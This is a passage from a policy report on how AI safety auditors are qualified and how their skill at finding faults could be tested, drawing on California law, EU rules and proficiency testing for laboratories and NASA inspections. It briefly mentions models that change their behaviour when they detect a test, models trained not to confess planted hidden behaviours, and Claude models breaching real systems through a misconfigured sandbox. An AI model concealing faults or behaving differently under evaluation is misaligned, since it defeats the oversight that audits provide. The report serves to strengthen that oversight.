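The law does not define "sufficient", so the agency's criteria will determine how demanding the threshold is. The agency could accept degrees and a list of past clients, but these would not show how many faults an auditor misses. It could also test applicants on models with planted faults, which SB 813 does not appear to rule out. California would then require auditors who want the title to demonstrate competence before they receive it.

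An earlier draft of the law would have had a new state commission write standards for the audits themselves. According to the California State Assembly, these would have included minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that went substantially beyond it. The final law instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with them. The agency must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore help shape the criteria for their own auditors, though the agency makes the final decision.

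The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. Missing a serious fault isn't a separate ground, although a bad enough miss could raise doubts about competence. Each IVO must report annually on its standards and methods and on changes to its governance, funding or application. The report need not include how many faults the IVO found or was later discovered to have missed.

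A developer might still want an audit because it could help in court. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. A later version replaced this defence with a presumption, which a victim could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

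The change limits the damage a bad audit can do. Under the earliest version, the hospital might have lost its case because a certified auditor had cleared the model. Under the final law, the developer can point to the clean audit in March, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never tried long conversations. Lawyers writing for Mondaq consider the provision's exact meaning unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. They also advise investors to look for unresolved deficiencies in audit reports. A developer that commissions an audit and ignores its findings could create evidence against itself.

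### When the California rules take effect

The original laws gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the IVO criteria and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought the deadlines forward to 1 May 2027 for the criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. Mondaq's summary gives both dates for the registry, but the order's May deadline applies only to the criteria.

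The order did not change the date when registration becomes compulsory, 1 January 2029, so for 13 months auditors will be able to register but will not have to. Those who register early will apparently take on the law's duties at once, while competitors who wait will not. Removal from the registry will also be a weak punishment until auditors must be registered to work.

The order also asked the agency for advice on several changes to state law. One would require large frontier developers to have IVOs working inside their laboratories. Another would require independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, using standards that an IVO had judged adequate. A third would have IVOs verify that a "kill switch" for frontier models works. The state was considering giving IVOs important new work before it had decided what an IVO must be able to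 do. Letting an IVO judge standards would be especially risky without a test of its competence, since an incompetent auditor could approve a weak standard and then pass every developer that met it.

### The November 2026 recommendations

The agency's advice, a report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* that Newsom released on 18 November 2026, went much further than the September laws. The agency had worked with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including AI governance researcher Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Random Lengths News reports that under its proposals, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. SB 813's criteria refer to AI systems "in operation", so they may not fit tests before release well.

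Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would need a licence under California's proposal. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have sufficient access to the models, turn the state's standards into test procedures, carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators could then compare different auditors' findings on similar models, which is difficult if each report goes only to the developer.

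CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licences of auditors who failed to maintain enough independence or technical expertise. Under SB 813, an IVO can already lose its designation over doubts about its competence, but the designation is optional. If the law made testing compulsory and only licensed auditors could do it, an auditor that lost its licence could no longer do the work. The state would still need to find out when an auditor's expertise had lapsed, which it could do by regularly retesting auditors on new planted faults. Without retests, regulators would again depend on complaints, or on a failure serious enough to attract attention.

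The experts also recommended that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Assignment would reduce the "soft pressure" to please the laboratories that Rif Saurous of METR described at a state Senate hearing in October. It would also prevent a developer from shopping for an auditor who finds little. But the state's judgment of competence would matter more, because a poor choice of auditor could affect several developers instead of one. Officials could reduce this risk by assigning auditors according to the kinds of faults they have shown they can find.

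None of this is law. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. In the statement CalMatters quotes, Becerra named incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models as his aims, but did not mention licences for auditors.

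### Illinois and New York State

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028 and uses the phrase "demonstrated competence", which appears closer to a competence threshold than AB 1405's list of certifications. The difference depends largely on whether auditors can demonstrate competence with credentials or only by finding deliberately planted faults.

New York State's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require an outside audit, so it sets no competence standard for auditors.

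### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for products and general-purpose models. Makers of some high-risk products, such as certain biometric systems and medical devices that use AI, need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Makers of most other systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those used in hiring and education, may do the assessment themselves.

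Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to have enough technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant types of AI. The body must be independent of the companies it assesses and able to judge the work of its subcontractors. It normally also needs liability insurance, which partly addresses the problem of auditors who cannot pay for the harm they fail to prevent.

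A national authority checks that the body meets these requirements before it starts work. The applicant can provide an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other documentary evidence. The European Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant provided a certificate and two months if it did not. The Act therefore sets a threshold that bodies must meet in advance, although it does not specify a minimum share of faults that a notified body must be able to find.

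If the body later falls short, the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. The authority must also assess how this affects certificates the body has already issued, and require it to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. California's laws have no equivalent. The EU's review of past certificates makes sense because an auditor who lacks the skill to find a fault in one system has probably missed similar faults in others.

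Notified bodies do not approve general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can evaluate these models itself or appoint experts to do so. The experts must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission, rather than the developer being evaluated, chooses the experts and judges whether they meet these criteria.

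For routine evaluations, the main guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risks, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being evaluated. The chapter gives three examples of suitable technical backgrounds: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method for the risk; or three years of applied work in a relevant field. These examples are more concrete than anything in the California laws, but they are all credentials rather than tests of ability.

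Developers who sign the code must normally also bring in qualified independent evaluators, who need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and suitable arrangements for security and confidentiality. There are two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot find anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

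The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also gives developers an incentive to set strict standards for evaluators. The developer makes the initial judgment about who is qualified, and a stricter standard makes its search more likely to fail, which lets it go ahead sooner based on its own tests. An official list of evaluators who had passed a common test would make a failed search harder to justify.

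### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required AI audits since 2023, so it is one of the few places with a record to examine. Under Local Law 144, employers who use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must obtain a bias audit no more than a year before using the tool and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them.

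The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop or use the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the law does not require any qualifications or experience, and no official approves auditors before they start work. The required calculations are fairly simple. Judging whether the data are suitable takes more skill, and the law provides no way to check whether the auditor has it.

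The first problem was that outsiders could find few audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had therefore posted an audit where the investigators could find it. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one who is ignoring the rules.

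The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit released in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were genuine and included the one the city had found, the department caught about 6% of them. Some may not have been violations, so the true share could be higher. Still, the comparison suggests that regulators need competence thresholds too, because a department that misses most violations by employers would probably struggle to recognise a poor audit.

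### Which rules test ability?

The White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that technology executives signed in September 2026, calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify a level of skill.

Among the binding rules, the EU's requirements for notified bodies provide the strongest check before an audit, because an authority examines each body's staff and procedures. AB 1405's registry mostly records credentials. AB 1405 also has a rule on audit teams' skills, but the state will usually investigate those skills only after a complaint. Local Law 144 requires neither credentials nor a test. SB 813 could provide the clearest test of ability if California's agency decides by May 2027 to count the faults that applicants find.

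| Rule | Who must be audited | What the auditor must show | Who checks, and when | If the auditor falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Nobody under this law | Paperwork to register; a suitably skilled team for each audit | The state, mainly after a complaint; registration is compulsory from 2029 | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | "Demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks | The state, before designation; criteria are due by 1 May 2027 | Suspension or loss of designation |
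| California's November 2026 recommendations (not law) | Developers of advanced models | Independence and technical expertise | The state, through licensing | Loss of licence |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Makers of some high-risk products | Experienced staff, independence and sound procedures | A national authority, before designation | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal; review of past certificates |
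| EU Code of Practice, outside evaluators | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Expertise in the risk and experience in testing models | The developer, when choosing an evaluator | No penalty for the evaluator |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Independence | Nobody, before the audit | The city can fine the employer; no penalty for the auditor |

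## What do voluntary and professional standards ask of evaluators?

California's new laws leave much of the detail to standards that others write, so a voluntary standard could determine how much skill an auditor legally needs. Few such standards exist yet for frontier models. NPR found in September 2026 that outside evaluators were working without a uniform set of rules.

Existing standards mostly specify how evaluators should do their work. Requirements for evaluators' competence are rarer and vaguer. An evaluator can follow a method exactly and still lack the judgment to notice that it does not fit the model being tested.

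### How a competence standard is enforced

In established industries, a standards body usually writes the criteria, an accreditation body uses them to check the assessor, and the assessor checks the client.

AI already has one such chain, for management systems. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, adding AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that a certification body meets the requirements and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation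 if it stops meeting them. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements.

Besides reviewing documents, accreditors normally watch a certification body's auditors at work with a client, which can expose a team that asks poor questions or accepts weak answers. But the observer does not know which faults the client has, and so cannot count the ones the team misses. Certification bodies must also define the competence each role requires and evaluate their own staff. ISO/IEC 17021-1 suggests evaluation methods including record reviews, interviews, observation and examinations. A certification body could rely on records and interviews without ever giving its auditors a problem with a known answer.

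Even an excellent auditor of management systems may be unable to test a model. Suppose the developer in the hospital example applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the risk of criminal misuse, put someone in charge of it, tested the safeguards and recorded the results. The company had done all of this, and its records would show very few failures in several thousand requests. It could earn the certificate even though its safeguards failed in long conversations. To find that fault, someone would have to know how attackers talk to models and test the safeguards the same way.

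ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, fits that kind of work more closely. It requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons are available, for instance through proficiency tests. This is much closer to a rule on ability than anything in the management-system standards. However, it would have little effect on AI evaluators until somebody ran a suitable comparison.

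### Britain's three routes

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered three routes it could start with: certifying or registering the people who do assurance work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. "Assurance" is the British term for checking AI systems and giving others grounds to trust them.

The government was cautious about all three because the market is young and the technical standards are immature. An accreditor needs a standard to accredit against, and certifying a process makes sense only if experts agree that the process works. The government therefore started with the people who do assurance work. It planned a group from across the field to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assurance firms need from their clients. *Going pro?* (2025),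 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also examines how AI assurance might become a profession.

A list of skills is easier to revise than an accreditation scheme, which is a practical reason to start with skills. If models change and a skill becomes obsolete, nobody has to withdraw a firm's certificate. But a list does not help a hospital or a regulator decide which evaluator to believe this year. Somebody must still check who has the skills, and Britain, out of caution, is postponing that step.

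### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to show how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the developer. The levels range from a short audit of one system to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor has a limited time, examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the developer. It might report that a model's safeguards withstood its tests, on the assumption that the developer supplied the same version it intends to release.
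- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and leaves less to the developer's word. It also covers risks across the company. The auditor could, for example, compare a public safety claim with internal test records, or ask about models that only employees use.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted and extends to the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
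- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception by the developer serious enough to change the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The levels describe the audit and don't specify how competent the auditor must be, but each higher level requires different abilities. Testing a chatbot's safeguards takes skill with prompts and knowledge of how criminals work. Checking a company's account of its own training runs means reading technical logs and noticing when something is missing. At AAL-4, the auditor would also need to recognise forged evidence. An evaluator who has shown they can test safeguards may still lack the other abilities, so a competence threshold would have to specify which audit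 level it applies to.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour changes. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. If the developer in the hospital example had replaced its model in June, the clean verdict from March would have expired before the September attack. For matters that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture, they propose periodic deep reviews, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

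Their plan also needs credible oversight of the auditors, which they list as the first condition for success. An "auditor of auditors" could review completed audits to check whether the conclusions were justified, which accreditation does not do. It could deliberately select audits with clean verdicts, since developers have no reason to dispute those.

Repeating a few audits would not reveal much, however. In the earlier example of a hundred models, the auditor cleared 85, of which four were faulty. If an overseer re-examined ten of those 85 at random and was no better at finding faults than the auditor, it would have about a three in four chance of finding none of the faulty models. An overseer would learn more by also examining how the auditor chose its tests and what it left out. This would take a highly skilled overseer, because one with the same blind spots as the auditor would approve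 the same mistakes.

### Government guides to method

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, drafted a guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. NIST (2026) announced in February that the draft was open for public comment.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in a document it completed in July 2026. The document is aimed particularly at outside evaluators and covers elicitation in more detail. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are running the test and exactly what they want to measure. If the ability has several parts, they should measure each one separately. They should then survey the available benchmarks and read some of the questions themselves where they can.

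The evaluator should check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. The evaluator should also check for contamination, which occurs when a model saw the questions or their format in training and can inflate its score. Finally, the questions should be varied enough, suitably difficult for the purpose, and numerous enough to support a conclusion.

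An evaluation with too few questions may not show whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can answer 70% of a certain kind of question, and the model scores 60% on a sample of 50. The usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true ability could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. If the model scored 60% on 500 questions, the margin would be about four points, and the evaluator could be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold.

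The NIST draft sets out three principles for designing a test. Results should be comparable, so the evaluator must grade every model's answers the same way, although the prompts may differ if the aim is to get each model's best performance. The test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. The evaluator should also balance thoroughness against cost. If the evaluator adjusts the prompts or the marking scheme, it should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

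The second principle might have prompted the auditor in the hospital example to try long conversations. But tests of safeguards are outside the document's scope, along with much else:

- designing new evaluations;
- interpreting the results;
- testing safeguards and red teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses requests;
- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks;
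- assessments by specialists of whether a model can do professional work in their field;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, a newer field.

The Network chose automated tests because new outside evaluators will probably run them first, and it may cover the other areas later. For agentic evaluations, it refers readers to other works, including NIST AI 800-2 and a METR protocol, on matters such as how to configure the closed environment in which an agent runs. An evaluator could therefore follow all of the July guidance without learning how to avoid a misconfigured environment like the one that let Claude models break into real computer systems.

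The gaps exist partly because the science is unsettled. According to UK AISI, the British institute that coordinates the Network, members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. They did not agree on how to do it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

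### What developers expect of outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report covers assessors' ability in more detail. It describes the practices of the Forum's member companies and ties the skills an assessor needs to the specific assessment.

An assessor who repeats a developer's tests needs technical knowledge of AI, a grasp of statistics and expertise in the risk being tested, such as biology for biological weapons. Repeating a test can reveal errors in the original code or show that a model's score changes sharply with small changes in wording. Reviewing a developer's methods takes a deeper understanding of evaluation. The reviewer must be able to tell, for example, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. Because the reviewer works from documents, they will not catch mistakes that appear only when the test runs.

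Some assessors review the whole argument that a model is safe. The Forum expects them to have experience with structured safety arguments and to anticipate how an attacker might exploit a weakness. They look for common reasoning errors, such as concluding that a model cannot do something because a test didn't show it, or assuming that attackers will not try simple techniques. Other assessors bring their own methods or attack the safeguards directly. Developers may also hire specialists just for their expertise or for extra help during busy periods.

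These descriptions would be a useful starting point for a competence test. For example, an examiner could give candidates a safety argument containing one of those reasoning errors and see who notices it. But the Forum does not propose a test or a pass mark, and it presents its report as a description of current and emerging practice. Its members decide for themselves whether an assessor is qualified.

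### What evaluators ask of developers

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They want every frontier company to let evaluators work inside it under five conditions. The evaluators should be independent of the company, open about their methods and findings, and protected from retaliation. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Companies should also bring in several evaluation organisations across the main areas of risk, each with "deep relevant technical expertise".

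That phrase is the letter's only requirement about ability, and the signatories do not say how anyone would verify it. They are much more specific about independence, saying that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier company. This would probably rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They know the obstacles first-hand, but they also stand to gain if companies must hire more evaluators, and a strict test of ability could exclude some of their organisations.

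AEF-1 is a voluntary standard on operating conditions and does not test the evaluator's skill. The letter cites it as an example of terms that could become standard and points to its early adoption. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in 2025, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. The forum's founding members include RAND, a Princeton University project, and several specialist nonprofits.

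Evaluators could at least tell readers who did the work. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, how the integrity of the process was protected, and how others can review the work. Most of the existing reports it examined left out important context such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), also proposes minimum disclosures, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. With reports like these, a regulator could notice that nobody on a team assessing a biological risk had worked in biology.

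| Standard or guide | Rules on method | Rules on ability | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | How to audit an AI management system | Competent audit staff | An accreditation body |
| AI Assurance Levels | Access, scope and evidence at each level | Deep expertise across several fields | An overseer of auditors, if one is created |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmark tests | No test of the evaluator | Nobody |
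| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated tests, mainly of capabilities | No test of the evaluator | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Common practice for several kinds of assessment | Skills suited to each kind | The developer |
| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | Openness about methods and findings | "Deep relevant technical expertise" | Not specified |

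### An attempt at consensus

The Evals-Consensus project has tried to settle what good practice is using the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer questions in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of each round. Its organisers registered the procedure in advance, which makes it harder to change the rules once the answers are in. They sought participants from government, industry, universities and evaluation practice, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter for researchers.

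The project published its first guidance by June, after a public consultation. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, which are again rules on method. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, the project's head of methodology, discussed the failures that worry him, including unclear reporting, developers who train models to the test, and models that change their behaviour when they detect a test.

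*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents another group's systematic review of published practices, done in preparation for a Delphi exercise on evaluation standards, apparently this one. Two reviewers worked on each step to limit bias, but the group acknowledges that the process depended on subjective judgment and that favouring highly cited work may have left out newer or marginal views. A Delphi study has a similar limitation. It can show that experts agree on a practice, which is useful to a regulator looking for a standard to adopt, but it cannot show whether evaluators who follow the practice find more faults.

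### Is the field ready for requirements?

Developers, evaluators and governments broadly agree that the science is immature. They disagree about what to do in the meantime.

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to keep their discretion over the use of outside assessors. It says developers bring them in "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and take their qualifications into account. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. If that is right, requiring every developer to use outside assessors could create work for people who are not good enough to do it.

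Those who signed the open letter want embedded evaluators at every frontier company now, with standards becoming stricter and more enforceable over time. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom also signed, would let auditors set their own measures and criteria. In the Forum's confirmatory reviews, the assessor works within the developer's framework, and so may do flawless work without ever examining a danger the developer left out. Auditors who choose their own tests can look for that danger, but they need more skill because they have to work out where to look.

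Governments have not agreed on what to require of evaluators. Britain is building up the profession before certifying anyone, while California must publish criteria for its official experts by May 2027. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for qualified outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a later report from the EU's AI Office, covers a workshop on the qualifications and independence that such evaluators should have. California has the least time of the three, and although there is plenty of published advice on how to run a test, there is no agreed way to tell whether an applicant is good at finding faults.

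## How can an auditor's ability to find faults be measured, and where should the pass mark be?

Testing auditors on planted faults is a form of proficiency testing, in which the examiner already knows the right answers. Medical laboratories and aircraft inspectors have taken similar tests for decades, and the rules for those tests deal with many of the problems a test for AI auditors would face.

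### Designing the test

To test applicants who say they can judge a model's safeguards, California's agency would first have to list the faults that an approved auditor must be able to find. For example, safeguards might fail in long conversations, in less common languages, or when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The agency could identify some types of fault from past incidents and ask specialists to suggest others.

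Each type of fault should include obvious and subtle versions. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, a guide for aircraft engineers, treats the chance of finding a crack as rising with the crack's size. Cracks that every inspector finds, or that every inspector misses, are of little use for measuring an inspector's ability. For tests that record only whether the inspector found each crack, the handbook recommends at least 60 cracks spread over a range of sizes.

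The examiner plants faults, for instance by training a model further so that its safeguards fail in one specific way. *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 language models with hidden behaviours that researchers planted, and the researchers also trained models not to confess. The examiner has to confirm that each fault appears, since an auditor should not lose marks for missing a fault that the training failed to produce.

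The test also needs to include models without faults, because otherwise an auditor could find every fault by flagging every model. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about NASA's inspections of spacecraft parts. For tests of crack detection, AFGROW recommends at least twice as many crack-free places as cracked ones. In a reanalysis for NASA of crack-detection data from the 1970s, Prosser (2023) noted that the original study could not estimate how often inspectors raised false alarms because it had no flawless specimens.

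Sound models should go through a similar amount of harmless extra training, so that auditors can't pick out the faulty ones by traces of tampering. A "sound" model is only one with no known fault, so an auditor who flags it may have found a real fault. The examiner should investigate before counting a false alarm.

Auditors should not know how many of the models are faulty or what the faults are. The staff who answer their questions should not know either, since they could give hints without meaning to. The share of faulty models should also change from test to test, because auditors who knew it was always a third could keep searching until they had flagged a third.

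The test should give auditors the same time and access as a real audit. If they usually get four days with a model, a four-week test won't show how well they find faults in four days. They should also use their normal tools. NASA's rule applies to a method and a specific inspector together, and *AuditBench* supports doing the same in AI because it found that some tools that performed well on their own did not help an AI agent investigate models.

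The auditors submit a written verdict on each model before they see any answers. They should have to describe a fault to earn credit for it. An auditor that flags a model for a fault it doesn't have, and misses the one it does have, has made two mistakes. The examiner repeats the test at set intervals with new faults.

### How the United States tests medical laboratories

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988 to ensure accurate and reliable laboratory testing. The government has since revised the proficiency testing rules, and most of the changes took effect in July 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

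Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a testing programme sends each laboratory at least five samples per round, usually in three rounds a year. In most fields, the programme compares each response with the answer given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants.

Some rounds must include samples with nothing to find, such as parasitology samples that contain no parasites. Laboratories also lose marks for reporting things that are not there. If a sample contains one organism and a laboratory reports it along with a second that isn't there, the laboratory scores 50% for that sample.

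The usual pass mark is 80%, or four correct answers out of five. It is 100% for blood typing and for checking whether a donor's blood is compatible with a patient's, where one mistake could kill someone. A laboratory that skips a round without an accepted excuse scores zero.

After a failed round, the laboratory must train its staff and correct the problem. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful" performance under the eCFR. The first time this happens, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rules, may order training or technical help instead of imposing sanctions, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it cannot show that it has tackled the problem. Sanctions can include suspending the laboratory's certificate for that kind of test. A suspension lasts at least six months,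 and the laboratory must pass two rounds in a row before CMS will consider reinstating the certificate, according to the eCFR.

Five samples are very few, but repeated rounds partly make up for this. If samples are independent, a laboratory that is right 60% of the time has about a one in three chance of passing any single round. Over three rounds, it has about a 74% chance of failing at least twice, compared with about 2% for a laboratory that is right 90% of the time. The scheme is therefore fairly good at catching poor laboratories over a year, although one pass is weak evidence that a laboratory is good.

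CLIA sets stricter rules for people who read Pap smears, the slides used to look for cervical cancer. Each reader takes a ten-slide test every year, with a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 90%. Anyone who fails must take another within 45 days. After a second failure, the reader gets extra training, and colleagues must re-examine all of that person's new slides. After a third failure, on a 20-slide test, the reader must stop work immediately and complete at least 35 hours of further education before trying again.

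The slide test penalizes serious mistakes more heavily. Each of the ten slides is worth 10 points, but calling a high-grade lesion or cancer "normal" costs 5. A reader who makes that mistake once fails, because nine correct answers then add up to only 85 out of 100. A doctor who instead calls one normal slide high-grade gets no points for it and can still pass with 90. Three certified doctors must agree on the correct answer for every slide, and a tissue sample must confirm any cancer or precancerous change, which makes the answer key stricter than for most tests.

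### Deriving a pass mark for AI auditors

A pass mark for AI auditors should depend on how many faulty models society is willing to let through. Let *p* be the share of models that have a serious fault, *s* the auditor's sensitivity, and *r* the highest acceptable chance that a model picked at random is faulty and the auditor clears it anyway. The auditor misses a share 1 − *s* of the faulty models, so the requirement is

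*p*(1 − *s*) ≤ *r*, or equivalently *s* ≥ 1 − *r*/*p*.

Suppose that 10% of models have a serious fault and the regulator will accept a 1% chance that any given audit clears a faulty model. The auditor must then have a sensitivity of at least 90%. These inputs, like those in the examples below, are illustrative because nobody knows the true share of faulty models.

An auditor that finds 27 of 30 planted faults scores 90%, but it may have been lucky. At 95% confidence, the result supports only a sensitivity (the share of faults an auditor finds) above about 76%. 95% confidence means here that an auditor with a sensitivity at or below that level would find 27 or more of the 30 faults at most one time in 20.

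A test needs at least 29 faults for a perfect score to show, with 95% confidence, that an auditor's sensitivity is above 90%. If each fault is an independent trial, an auditor with a sensitivity of exactly 90% finds all of *n* faults with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29. NASA uses the same minimum for one of its approved tests, which requires inspectors to show a 90% chance of detecting a flaw of a given size. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 46 faults, and if it allows two, it needs 61.

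Small tests provide much weaker evidence. An auditor that finds three faults out of three has shown only that its sensitivity is above about 37%. Even if the auditor in the hospital example had found all ten faults planted in the January test, the result would have supported only a sensitivity above about 74%.

The 29-fault test would fail many good auditors. An auditor with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of the perfect score needed to pass, and even one with 98% would fail almost half the time. A longer test costs more but fails fewer good auditors. With 61 faults and two misses allowed, the auditor with 98% sensitivity would pass about 88% of the time, while one with exactly 90% would still pass less than 5% of the time.

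Examiners must choose the number of faults in a test in advance. If an examiner responds to one miss in a 29-fault test by adding 17 faults, for a total of 46, an auditor with exactly 90% sensitivity would pass about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. Retakes cause a similar problem, because the same auditor would have about a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh 29-fault tests. A regulator should therefore limit the number of attempts or demand more from anyone who has already failed.

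False alarms need a limit too. An examiner who followed the two-to-one recommendation would add 58 sound models to 29 faulty ones. An auditor that cleared all 58 would have shown a false-positive rate below about 5%. According to Koshti and colleagues, NASA sets no fixed limit on false alarms and leaves each programme to agree on one. Their examples use 1%. To demonstrate that rate, an auditor that answered only "faulty" or "sound" would have to clear all of 299 sound models.

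The time this test requires is a serious obstacle. At 20 business days for each of 87 models, one team would need about seven years to finish. An examiner could shorten the test by giving auditors narrower tasks that take a day each, although the results would provide little evidence of their ability to plan a full audit. The examiner could also spread the test over several years, as CLIA does, and let auditors do limited work in the meantime.

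An examiner could also collect more information from each model. Koshti and colleagues describe a NASA method that can use fewer than 29 flaws because it records how strongly an instrument responds to each flaw, not just whether the inspector found it. AI auditors could similarly rate their suspicion of each model from 0 to 100. But the NASA method makes assumptions about how the signals vary, and an examiner would have to check whether auditors' ratings vary in a similar way.

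### How much a clean verdict is worth

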